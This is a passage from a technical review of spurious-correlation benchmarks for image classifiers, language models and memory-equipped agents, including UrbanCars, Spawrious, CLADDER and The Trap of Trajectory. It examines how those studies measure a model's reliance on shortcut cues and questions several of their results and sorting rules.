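Sagawa and colleagues do not explain the source of this correlation, but several explanations are plausible. Gender may influence whether people dye their hair, in which case the cue causes the label, which none of the three mechanisms covers. Selection may also contribute, if blond women are more likely than blond men to become famous. If gender does affect hair colour, strict counterfactual invariance is also the wrong goal. A man might have had different hair if he had been a woman, so a model whose answer had to stay the same under that change could not use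 hair at all. The benchmark is meant to reward a model whose answer stays the same when the face changes and the hair does not.

Besides gender, the "blond" label correlates with heavy makeup and with the dataset's "attractive" label, as Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues suggests how closely such features overlap. Their method, group DRO, minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss, so it requires group labels. In the group definitions, they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when gender was used and 37.8% for ERM. Low accuracy on blond men may therefore come from reliance on makeup, facial shape or both.

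### Two cues in UrbanCars

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues designed UrbanCars to study models that have more than one cue available. Each image shows a car against a background, with a second object beside the car. Sedans and hatchbacks are "urban" cars, and trucks and vans are "country" cars. The urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and the urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. The country backgrounds include forest and field roads, and the country objects include cows and horses.

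Each cue matches the label in 95% of training images, independently of the other cue given the label. Li and colleagues state this independence but draw no causal graph. Their procedure generates both cues from the label. Both cues match in 90.25% of training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set contains all combinations equally often.

The table shows a model's accuracy on data like the training data, then how many percentage points it gains or loses when the background, the object or both point to the wrong label. The SUBG method discards training images until all known groups are the same size.

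| Method | Cue labels it received | Accuracy (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| SUBG | background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| SUBG | object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
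| SUBG | both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Methods given labels for only one cue became less sensitive to that cue and more sensitive to the other. With background labels, SUBG lost 36.4 points when the object was misleading, more than three times as much as ERM. With object labels, it lost 60.2 points when the background was misleading, about four times as much as ERM. Labels for both cues helped, but they left SUBG with about 1% of the training images, because it shrinks every group to the size of the rarest.

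Li and colleagues leave the theory to future work, but simple arithmetic accounts for part of the effect. Each cue alone favours its usual label by 19 to 1. If one cue is right and the other wrong, they cancel and the prediction depends on the car. If both are wrong, they favour the wrong label by 361 to 1, which fits ERM's collapse in the last column. Once a model learns to ignore backgrounds, a correct background no longer offsets a misleading object, so the object changes more predictions even if the model gives it no more weight than before.

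The SUBG results are consistent with this. When SUBG was trained with background labels, a misleading object lowered its accuracy by about the same amount whether the background was right (36.4 points) or wrong (35.8), as we would expect if it ignored backgrounds. When both cues were misleading, its accuracy fell about half as much as ERM's. The training worked as intended for the background, but it made the model worse on images where only the object was misleading.

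Several methods that guess the cue labels train an ordinary model (ERM) briefly and assume that whatever it learns first is the shortcut. This causes a further problem in UrbanCars, where both the background and an object are shortcuts. After one pass through the training data, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One of these methods, EIIL, increased reliance on the object when it used the model from the first pass (−24.7 points) and on the background when it used the model from the second (−21.5).

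Li and colleagues propose training several final layers, each on images with a different cue altered, and combining their outputs. This method lost only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points in the three conditions. It doesn't need a label for each image, but the designer must know what both cues are.

### One-to-one and many-to-many cues in Spawrious

For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, instead of pasting them together. The images show bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six settings. The prompts named the breed, the place, the time of day and sometimes the fur and pose. The researchers then ran an image-captioning model on each image and dropped those whose captions did not mention the dog. The full set has 152,064 images.

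In the one-to-one version, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share a fifth background. In the test set, each breed appears against a background that was paired with another breed in training, except that corgis at the medium difficulty level all appear in snow. No training image at that level shows snow, so errors on these corgis may reflect an unfamiliar background rather than a misleading one.

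The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. At the hard level, bulldogs and dachshunds are always on a beach in the first environment and always in snow in the second, while labradors and corgis are always on a mountain or in a desert. The background therefore narrows the four possible breeds to two. In the test set, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

The many-to-many pattern adds a kind of cue that the other datasets lack. No training image breaks the pattern, so there are no rare examples to give extra weight. Comparing the two environments does not expose it either, because the background narrows the choice equally well in both. IRM should therefore gain little over ERM. It scored 60.9% against ERM's 58.7% on the hard level, but did much better than ERM on the medium level and worse on the easy one. These 2023 results used ResNet-50, a standard image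 network, pretrained on ordinary photographs. None of the six methods reached 70% on the hard level, though all scored 98–99% on data like the training data.

Lynch and colleagues define the kind of feature they study as one that neither causes the class nor results from it, which seems to rule out a label-generated cue. But their method of generating images is consistent with more than one causal structure. The program writes breed and place into the same prompt, so one could say that the breed determines the place, that a prior choice of combination determines both, or that the designers selected from a pool of combinations. The breed named in the prompt causes the picture, so the task is anti-causal, and the conditional test of reliance is correct under all three readings.

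### What a designer must hold fixed

To compare two mechanisms, or two cues, a designer has to keep everything else that affects reliance the same.

Class imbalance makes the background cue in Waterbirds stronger in one direction than the other, although 95% of each class appears on its matching background. The smallest group has 56 images of waterbirds on land, which is 5% of all waterbirds, so about 1,100 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds. Because landbirds are more than three times as common, about 98% of images with a land background show landbirds, while only about 85% of those with a water background show waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues cite work by Idrissi and colleagues in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. Spawrious already has equal numbers of each breed, so balancing the classes can't make it easier. The COCO training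 sets also avoid the asymmetry by showing each object in exactly half the images.

Cue strength needs a precise definition because it can mean either the share of each class with its usual cue or the share of each cue value with its usual class. The two agree only if the classes and cue values are balanced. With several environments, the designer must match both the average strength and the difference between environments, since IRM depends on that difference.

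Two cues that predict the label equally well can still differ in how easy they are to see. In UrbanCars, the background and an added object, such as a fire hydrant, each match the label 95% of the time, yet ERM first picked up the background, which takes up more of the picture. In Spawrious, the easy and medium many-to-many levels have the same structure and proportions, and differ only in which breeds are paired with which places. ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 83.8% on the easy level and 53.1% on the medium one. Lynch and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the difference, and they chose the levels based on how poorly ERM did on them.

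This gap may also reflect the quality of the core feature, since some breeds may be harder to recognize in some settings. The Colored MNIST calculation shows that changing the label noise alone can reverse which feature the best model follows. Designers can also weaken the core feature by choosing classes that look alike, which is why Lynch and colleagues used dog breeds. If one version of a dataset has noisier labels or more similar classes than another, a difference in reliance cannot be attributed to the causal mechanism.

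Scores depend on the model and how it was trained, as well as on the dataset. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60.0% after 300 passes through the data, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* also warns that controlling the strength of a correlation does not guarantee that a model relies on it. Partly for such reasons, results may not carry over between datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) report in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another.

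### Large pretrained models

Most of the scores above come from networks that are small by current standards. Li and colleagues also tested larger models, using a cue they found in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. They put a similar watermark on every validation image, so only the cue changed. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The best-known version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, lost only about 4 points. But its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, so it too associated the watermark with cartons. LAION, a web collection used to train other versions of CLIP, also contains pictures of cartons with such watermarks.

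Larger models showed the same trade-off between cues. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, lost 19.8 points of accuracy when textures and drawing styles changed, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary network of the same design. But when backgrounds changed, SWAG lost 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary network. Li and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of SWAG for this comparison. When they adjusted the whole network, the background loss fell to 4.4 points.

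More recently, Bender and colleagues examined a simple classifier, built on the large vision model DINOv3, that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They used a generative model to edit one feature of an image at a time and looked for edits that changed the prediction. Forty of the edits to the feature "tracks" did so. The edited images also showed that the classifier responded to a central view down a receding track rather than to rails in general, so the feature's name was misleading. After they retrained the classifier on edited images, its average accuracy across combinations of class and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. An accuracy score alone would hardly have revealed that the classifier relied on this cue.

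## Spurious patterns in tests of language models and agents

The designers of the image datasets put the cue into the training data, but a language-model agent can also pick up a spurious pattern after training, from its own memory. A coincidence in its stored notes can influence its next action, which is then recorded in those notes. *The Trap of Trajectory* (May 2026) searches records of agents' behaviour for such patterns, plants them in agents' memories and tests whether the agents act on them. It reports that memory improves ordinary performance but also makes agents more likely to follow a spurious pattern. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the agents without memory never saw the planted records.

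### Finding patterns in an agent's records

The search starts from trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. In one example from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts by typing commands, the goal is to put a cooled tomato on the countertop. The agent looks around, goes to countertop 3, takes the tomato, goes to the fridge, cools the tomato and puts it on countertop 1. The algorithm processes a collection of such records in three stages.

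1. Split each trajectory into steps. A step ends whenever the agent reads from its memory or writes to it. Each step supplies four variables: the query, the state of the memory, the agent's reasoning and its response. The trajectory as a whole adds context variables, such as the type of task.
2. Build a causal graph. Nothing in a later step can cause anything in an earlier one. Recorded actions and observations supply the arrows within a step, and each context variable gets an arrow to the steps it governs.
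3. List every pair of variables that are statistically associated but have no directed path between them, meaning no chain of arrows leading from one to the other. Then sort the pairs into categories.

The sorting applies three tests in order:

- If the two variables share a parent in the graph, the pair counts as explicit (observed) confounding.
- Otherwise, if "no recorded mediating path" connects them, it counts as unmeasured confounding.
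- Otherwise, if one variable and a true cause of the other have a common effect, it counts as collider bias.

The paper gives an example of each for the tomato task. Agents with a "cool-and-place" task tend to visit the fridge early and tend to succeed, so early visits correlate with success. The record includes the common cause, which is the type of task. Well-tuned agents explore in a spiral and succeed more often, but the record doesn't include how well tuned an agent is. For collider bias, a lucky pickup location and efficient cooling both make a trajectory short. If the memory system retrieves short trajectories more often, picking up the tomato from countertop 3 will seem linked to success.

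The fridge is a doubtful example of a feature with no causal path to success, because the agent has to reach the fridge before it can cool the tomato, and cooling leads to success in the paper's own graph. At most, the order of the visits is incidental.

### Problems with the sorting rules

As printed, the rules probably leave the collider category empty. A mediating path normally means a chain of arrows from one variable to the other, and the algorithm has already excluded every pair with such a chain. Any remaining pair without a shared parent would then count as unmeasured confounding before reaching the collider test. The rules work better if "mediating path" means any route, whatever the direction of its arrows, though that would be an unusual use of "mediating". The countertop example would then reach the collider test, because it contains the route pickup location → short trajectory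 ← efficient cooling → success.

A collider pair must also be associated in the data for the algorithm to consider it. Pickup location and success are associated only among the short trajectories, so a search through complete records would not list them.

The test for a shared parent, by contrast, may be too broad. If the type of task governs every step, it has an arrow to each one, so any two variables from those steps share it as a parent. Almost every pair would then count as observed confounding. The finished benchmark has similar numbers of pairs in all three categories, so the designers presumably applied rules that differ from the printed ones.

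The label "unmeasured confounding" covers any association the graph fails to explain. A pair of variables would receive it if they had an unrecorded common cause, if an arrow were missing from the graph, or if their association arose by chance. If only chains of arrows count as mediating paths, a pair with a recorded common cause would also receive it when that cause is two arrows away from one of the variables, because the test for a shared parent covers only direct parents.

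How much the graph leaves unexplained depends on how the designers built it, and the paper gives two accounts of this. The main text says they built it directly from time order, recorded actions and context. An appendix says they used the PC algorithm, a statistical method that starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes a link when the two variables are independent given some set of the others, and then works out the directions of as many remaining links as it can. According to the appendix, the datasets' documentation constrained the algorithm. For example, ALFWorld's formal description of the cooling action fixes an arrow from that action to the tomato's temperature.

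The choice matters most for hidden common causes. A graph built only from the structure of the records has no arrow from spiral exploration to success, so the pair goes on the list. PC assumes there are no hidden common causes. Exploration and success remain dependent whichever recorded variables it holds fixed, so PC keeps the link between them, and time order makes it an arrow from exploration to success. The pair now has a directed path and comes off the list. The appendix therefore turns to FCI, an extension of PC that marks a suspected hidden cause with a two-headed arrow. This mark is better evidence of a hidden cause than a missing path is, but the main text's sorting rules do not use it.

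### Checking the pairs

The designers accepted a pair only if two further checks confirmed it. One asks whether the suspected common cause C accounts for the entire association between X and Y. For numerical variables it uses the partial correlation,

$$r_{XY \mid C} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XC}\, r_{YC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XC}^2)(1 - r_{YC}^2)}},$$

which is the correlation that remains at a fixed value of C. In the fridge example, the paper reports a correlation of 0.62 between visiting the fridge first and success, and 0.03 at a fixed type of task.

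These figures are hard to reconcile with the data. The type of task (cool-and-place or not) can bring 0.62 down to 0.03 only if it has a correlation of at least 0.62 with success. The ALFWorld analysis used 1,200 expert trajectories, a sixth of them from cool-and-place tasks. With a correlation that high, at most about a fifth of the other trajectories could have succeeded, even if all the cool-and-place ones did. Experts should not fail that often, so the figures may be illustrative, or they may describe other records, such as those the designers planted.

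The check also treats a correlation as absent if it is not statistically significant, so it can miss real correlations in small samples. With only 81 trajectories from WebShop, a simulated online shop, it would treat a partial correlation of about 0.2 as absent.

In the other check, the designers edited the records. For ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, they replayed trajectories with one variable fixed. For WebShop and LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, they had a language model rewrite the relevant passage, although another appendix states that neither check involves a language model. The association should disappear when the common cause is fixed and persist when it can vary.

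Researchers cannot hold a common cause fixed if it is missing from the data, and the reported results for unmeasured confounding follow no single rule. In the spiral example, the paper treats a correlation with success that persists when exploration is held fixed as confirmation, but a variable that never varies has no correlation with anything. In a WebShop example, sellers with large marketing budgets write polished descriptions and also stock suitable products. Here the paper instead treats the absence of a correlation as confirmation, and it compares sellers with different budgets although the catalogue does not include budgets.

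The collider result in the tomato example is also puzzling, because the link between pickup location and success reportedly vanishes when the number of steps is fixed. If the number of steps is a collider, comparing trajectories of equal length should create the link. Intervening to make every trajectory the same length would not create it, but that seems hard to do without changing what the agent does.

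### The questions and the score

The procedure produced 21,972 pairs.

| Dataset | Records analysed | Observed confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1,200 trajectories | 1,198 | 1,024 | 1,137 | 3,359 |
| ScienceWorld | 191 trajectories | 2,041 | 2,315 | 1,904 | 6,260 |
| LoCoMo | 10 conversations | 621 | 538 | 649 | 1,808 |
| WebShop | 81 trajectories | 3,512 | 3,187 | 3,846 | 10,545 |

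The evidence is less varied than the total number of pairs suggests. Nearly half the pairs come from the 81 shopping trajectories, at about 130 per trajectory, so many of them must overlap.

The designers planted each pattern in the agent's memory and left the task unchanged. For the fridge pattern, they filled the memory with records in which an early visit to the fridge coincides with success. They then questioned the agent mid-trajectory in about 40% of cases and at the end in about 60%. The mid-trajectory questions test whether the pattern misleads the agent while it chooses actions, and the final questions test its conclusions. The paper does not report how many records each pattern takes up or how strong the correlation among them is. Differences between the three categories could therefore reflect the strength of the cue, as in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues.

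The paper counts "yes" as the spurious answer to the fridge question, "Given the agent visited the fridge first, will this task succeed?" But the question asks for a prediction, and a confounded feature is useful evidence for a prediction when the common cause is unknown. If most of the remembered runs that began at the fridge succeeded, "yes" is a sensible answer. A better question would be whether sending the agent to the fridge first would improve its chances, because the correlation does not answer that. Some of the paper's questions are of this kind, such as whether systematic note-taking is necessary for an experiment to succeed.

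The spurious answer is "yes" in nearly all the sample questions, so an agent that tends to say "yes" to any question would look as if it had followed the planted patterns.

The paper scores the agents by a "spurious reasoning ratio" but gives no formula for it in the main text or the appendices. The most natural reading is the percentage of questions to which the agent gives the spurious answer. It could also be the percentage of the agent's explanations that mention the pattern, or the percentage of its errors that fit the pattern, and these numbers could differ a lot. In each case, the ratio describes an agent's behaviour under one condition, whereas showing reliance in the strict sense requires comparing its behaviour across conditions that differ only in the pattern.

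### Results with and without memory

The experiments covered four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 turn each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the entries most similar to the query. G-Memory and AriGraph store entries as nodes in a network and retrieve them by following links. The experiments paired each system with three language models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral Small 3.2. The table shows Qwen's results in per cent. Each cell gives the figure without memory, then the range across the four systems.

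| Dataset | Accuracy on the original tasks | Ratio, observed confounding | Ratio, unmeasured confounding | Ratio, collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 51.9; 63.7–86.2 | 10.6; 39.5–52.7 | 7.3; 61.8–77.4 | 15.8; 33.2–45.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1; 61.7–82.6 | 11.7; 34.8–47.5 | 21.4; 46.2–62.3 | 9.6; 49.5–74.6 |
| LoCoMo | 27.4; 31.9–74.1 | 7.9; 43.7–71.5 | 12.6; 42.6–88.2 | 18.5; 31.8–58.7 |
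| WebShop | 29.7; 44.3–83.5 | 14.3; 51.4–63.8 | 8.9; 38.7–52.1 | 11.7; 62.5–86.4 |

Every memory system raised accuracy and all three ratios. Some of the accuracy gains are within the spread between runs. For example, Mem0 raised Qwen's accuracy on LoCoMo from 27.4% to 31.9%, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 4.5 points. The ratios rose by at least 13 points and usually by much more.

The rise in the ratios shows that agents are often misled by misleading records when they can read them, but not that memory makes an agent more prone to spurious reasoning. The patterns exist only in the memory, so an agent without memory never sees them. For example, one question is whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral "based on past memories", and an agent without memories has nothing to consult. Its ratio indicates roughly how often an agent gives the spurious answer without having seen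 the pattern.

A fairer comparison would put the same questions to the same memory system twice, once with the planted records and once with records in which runs that began at the fridge fail as often as they succeed. The benchmark tests each system with a clean memory, but only on the original tasks. Pasting the planted records into the prompt of an agent without memory would also help. If that agent went wrong just as often, the problem would lie in how language models read such records, not in memory systems.

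Unmeasured confounding had the highest ratio in 24 of the 36 combinations of model, memory system and dataset outside LoCoMo. The paper describes it as the hardest category on every dataset except LoCoMo, because retrieval has no record of the common cause to filter on. That cannot fully explain the results on ALFWorld, where unmeasured confounding had the highest ratio with all four memory systems when the model was Llama or Qwen, but the lowest with all four when the model was Mistral, even though Mistral's records also lack the common cause.

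The paper also reports that the network-based systems are especially vulnerable to observed confounding on LoCoMo, where repeated co-occurrence strengthens the links between entries. The Llama and Mistral results fit this, but with Qwen, Mem0 had the highest ratio in that category (71.5%), and it has no such links.

*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a remedy, CAMEL, which adjusts the embeddings. When the agent stores an entry, CAMEL subtracts the average of the earlier entries from the same step, to remove what they share only because of their context. At retrieval, it ranks an entry lower if its embedding lies along directions that vary more between steps than within them. With Llama and A-Mem on ALFWorld, the ratio fell from 31.7% to 12.7% for observed confounding, from 48.3% to 29.0% for unmeasured confounding, and from 24.9% to 6.5% for collider bias, while accuracy rose from 58.4%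 to 66.0%. This is a better comparison than the one with no memory, because both agents had access to a memory with planted patterns.

It is less clear why the subtraction works. The first entry in a step has no predecessors, so CAMEL stores it unchanged. According to the description of the search algorithm, a step ends at every write. Every entry would then be the first in its step, and the subtraction would have no effect. Elsewhere, though, the paper allows several entries per step, and it reports that ratios for observed confounding rose when the designers removed the subtraction, so the experiments presumably allowed several entries per step.

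### Questions about common causes, chains and colliders

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests language models with questions about common causes, chains and colliders among everyday events. The shortcut it targets is similar wording, so its "confounder" dataset contains questions about confounders and does not test whether models rely on confounded cues.

In one example, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second is whether the monsoon season increases both (yes). One question goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that gives each test question the answer of the most similar training question will always be wrong, as it would be on an inverted test set.

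To stop models from answering from the form of the question alone, Wang and colleagues gave half the sets of events a different structure, which swaps the answers. In one such set, typing practice increases typing speed, and the city's budget week affects neither. They also wrote half the questions in each of two styles. The table shows Llama-3.2-3B's percentage accuracy on 1,000 test questions per column.

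| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning gradually removed from the training objective | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the low scores after answer-only training as a sign that the model relied on similar wording. If it had, accuracy should have fallen far below 50%. Instead it fell only from 52.9% to 52.4% for common causes and rose slightly for chains and colliders. If the model copied the answer to the similar training question some of the time and otherwise did as well as before, that drop would mean it copied about 1% of the time. A simpler explanation is that it learned little, since the training adjusted only a small set of added weights over three passes through the data.

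In a repeat of the test with IBM-PowerMoE-3B, accuracy fell by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.4 points after training on answers. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these drops could easily be due to chance. Relying on the wording shortcut would lower a model's score on the benchmark, but there is little evidence that either model relied on it.

Training models on written reasoning helped a great deal. The reasoning includes the relevant structure, such as the fact that no directed path leads from X to Y, so these models received more information than models trained only on answers.

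A further experiment added the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning for every question. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full written reasoning and by 9.2 points for the one whose training gradually removed the reasoning. Because the passage was the same for every question, it could not predict the answer and served only as a distraction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take the smaller drop as evidence of less reliance on spurious correlations. The gradual method also had a built-in advantage, because it removes the earliest words from the training objective first and the irrelevant passage came first. Wang and colleagues suggest that this schedule may teach a model to ignore such passages.

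### Cues left by a question generator

A benchmark can also contain cues that nobody intended. CLADDER, released in 2023, is a program that writes yes-or-no questions about causes. It picks a causal graph, a story and a set of probabilities, turns them into text and computes the answer. Since it can always write new questions, a model should not be able to score well by memorizing old ones. Clarke, Karn and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026) that a model can instead learn patterns in how the program writes questions.

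Many of CLADDER's questions ask whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome. Comparing the first two probabilities in the text almost always gives the answer, even when the question includes as many as seven. This comparison is a shortcut only for some of the graphs, because it is the correct method when nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome. In the questions about collider bias, one variable never affects the other, so the answer is always "no" if the question asks whether it does and "yes" if the question asks whether it does not. As with the sentence pairs that Joshi and colleagues discuss, a model has to read the word "not" to answer correctly, but the flaw is that CLADDER has no collider questions for which reading that word is not enough.

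To test how many questions could be answered from such cues alone, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees. It received only surface features, such as question length, the presence of certain phrases and which of two probabilities was larger. It answered 86.8% of all questions correctly, and 100% of those about collider bias.

Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned four open language models that had probably not seen CLADDER before. Their initial accuracies were between 52.1% and 63.9%. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved at about the same rate as one with 32 billion, which Clarke and colleagues consider more typical of learning surface patterns than of learning to reason. This is weak evidence at best, because models of different sizes might also learn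 a correct method at similar rates.

A better test is whether the skill carries over to other questions. On CounterBench, an independently made set of causal questions with a similar design, the same four models scored between 50.4% and 50.8% before fine-tuning and between 59.2% and 71.5% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLADDER examples. This goes against the paper's general claim that high performance on CLADDER does not generalize, which is based on commercial models. But the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so some of the surface patterns carry over too, and the improvement does not prove that the models reason causally.

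Clarke and colleagues think commercial models also do well on CLADDER because its questions were in their training data and the models learned the patterns. When the researchers deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from almost always right to almost always wrong. Because "hard" does not predict the answer, this is a sign of instability rather than reliance on a cue.

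The scores by type of question count against this explanation. A model that had learned CLADDER's patterns should do best on collider bias, where a single word reveals the answer. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% on those questions and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%, although GPT-5.5 reached 94.5%. On counterfactual questions with deterministic rules, the random forest did no better than guessing, at 48.6%, while the three GPT models scored between 88.9% and 94.0%. The commercial models also stayed near 50% on CounterBench, where the fine-tuned models and the random forest did better. If commercial models use shortcuts on CLADDER, those shortcuts are probably different from the ones the random forest found.

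Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simpler model trained on the same public data. For the questions about agents' memories, the simplest baseline would be a rule that always answers "yes".

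## Measuring reliance by changing the spurious feature

Even when researchers can edit the cue directly, they have to choose which differences in the output to count and make sure the edit changed nothing else. They use at least five measures, which can rank the same models differently.

### Five measures

Let f(x) be the class that a model predicts for an input x with label y, and let x′ be the same input with the cue changed or removed. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to k, the class that the cue favours. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

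| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on an inverted test set | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$, where the cue always misleads |
| Gap between groups | accuracy where the cue fits the label − accuracy where it does not |
| Flip rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq f(x'_i)]$ |
| Change in probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[p_k(x'_i) - p_k(x_i)\right]$ |
| Excess correlation | $\rho(\hat{y}, z) - \rho(y, z)$, where ŷ is the model's score, y the human one and z the cue |

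Accuracy on an inverted test set depends on both how much a model relies on the cue and how well it uses the core feature. A model that doesn't use the cue and classifies 70% of examples correctly from the core feature scores 70%. A model that would score 90% without the cue but loses 20 points when the cue points to the wrong label also scores 70%.

The gap between groups avoids this by comparing the same model's performance on each group. But if the groups contain different examples, one may be harder regardless of the cue, as with the collapsed lungs that had no chest drain. Testing the model on the same examples, once with a helpful cue and once with a misleading one, solves that problem.

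The flip rate can be computed without labels. It counts only changes that cross the decision threshold, so a fall in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. It also includes changes that cancel out in accuracy. If an edit in a two-class task turns 10% of the predictions from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate is 20%. In general, the flip rate is at least as large as the change in accuracy.

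The change in probability captures smaller shifts and shows their direction, but its size depends on how confident the model was initially. A drop of 2 in the log-odds lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.12, but lowers a probability of 0.99 only to 0.93. Increases and decreases can also cancel out when averaged.

The excess correlation requires no edits, which reduces the work needed to compute it but also makes it hard to interpret. It is most useful for cues that are difficult to change.

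### Two actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues tested reliance by editing film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with "Morgan Freeman" or "Adam Sandler". Freeman's name was paired with positive reviews and Sandler's with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The classifier, which had the same design as in their other experiments, then rated three versions of each test review: the original, one with the name that matched its sentiment, and one with the name that didn't.

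With ERM, accuracy was 0.759 on the original reviews, 0.870 with a helpful name and 0.574 with a misleading one. The spread between the best and worst conditions was 0.870 − 0.574 = 0.296. The misleading name alone lowered accuracy by 0.759 − 0.574 = 0.185. Accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate, so adding the misleading name must have changed at least 18.5% of the predictions.

With IRM at a penalty weight of λ = 100, the three accuracies were 0.716, 0.726 and 0.671, a spread of only 0.055. By this measure the penalty removed most of the reliance. But the main summary measure in the experiment is a signed average over the two classes,

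$$\text{accuracy change} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{neg}} + G_{\text{pos}}\right),$$

where $G_{\text{neg}}$ is the accuracy lost on negative reviews when Freeman's name goes in, and $G_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy lost on positive reviews when Sandler's does. A loss in one class and a gain in the other can cancel. The last column of the table shows what happens without the signs. It averages the sizes of the two gaps and is not in the original paper.

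| Method | Pooled accuracy | $G_{\text{neg}}$ | $G_{\text{pos}}$ | Signed average | Unsigned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.739 | 0.221 | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 0.745 | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| IRM, λ = 25 | 0.740 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 0.732 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 0.726 | 0.124 | −0.001 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
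| IRM, λ = 100 | 0.704 | 0.148 | −0.051 | 0.049 | 0.100 |

The best value of λ depends on the measure. Pooled accuracy over all three versions of the reviews is highest at λ = 10, the signed average is lowest at λ = 100, and the unsigned average is lowest at λ = 75. ERM even has higher pooled accuracy than IRM at λ = 100, although ERM is much more sensitive to the names, because its gains from helpful names offset much of its losses from misleading ones.

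Raising λ from 75 to 100 improves the signed average but makes the model more sensitive to the names. Freeman's name now lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points instead of 12.4, and Sandler's name raises accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points. About a tenth of all predictions must have flipped, twice as many as one would infer from the signed average. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that these opposite effects cancel in the average, and suggest that the two names may have unequal associations in DistilBERT's representation.

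At λ = 100, both names shift predictions towards "positive", so the classifier may be responding to something the two edits have in common, such as replacing a little-known name with a famous one. Inserting the name of a third actor, who had no link with the label in training, would help distinguish a response to the planted cue from a response to the edit itself.

Reliance also depended on how common the names were, but it did not rise steadily with their frequency. ERM's signed average was 0.186 with names in 5% of the training reviews, 0.160 with 10% and 0.291 with 25%. The best penalty also changed with frequency. At 25%, λ = 50 reduced the signed average to 0.115 and raised pooled accuracy from 0.717 to 0.728, although the same penalty had lowered accuracy when names were rare.

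### Rules that a program can check

The names were easy to test because the designers had planted them. For ordinary data, someone first has to guess the cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the guessing and the editing. It prompts GPT-4o with small batches of unlabelled examples to find surface patterns that recur but should not matter to the task. GPT-4o has to write each pattern, such as "the two sentences share more than two words", as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. The same line can then find the pattern in the training data and check that an edit has removed it.

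For MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the procedure went as follows.

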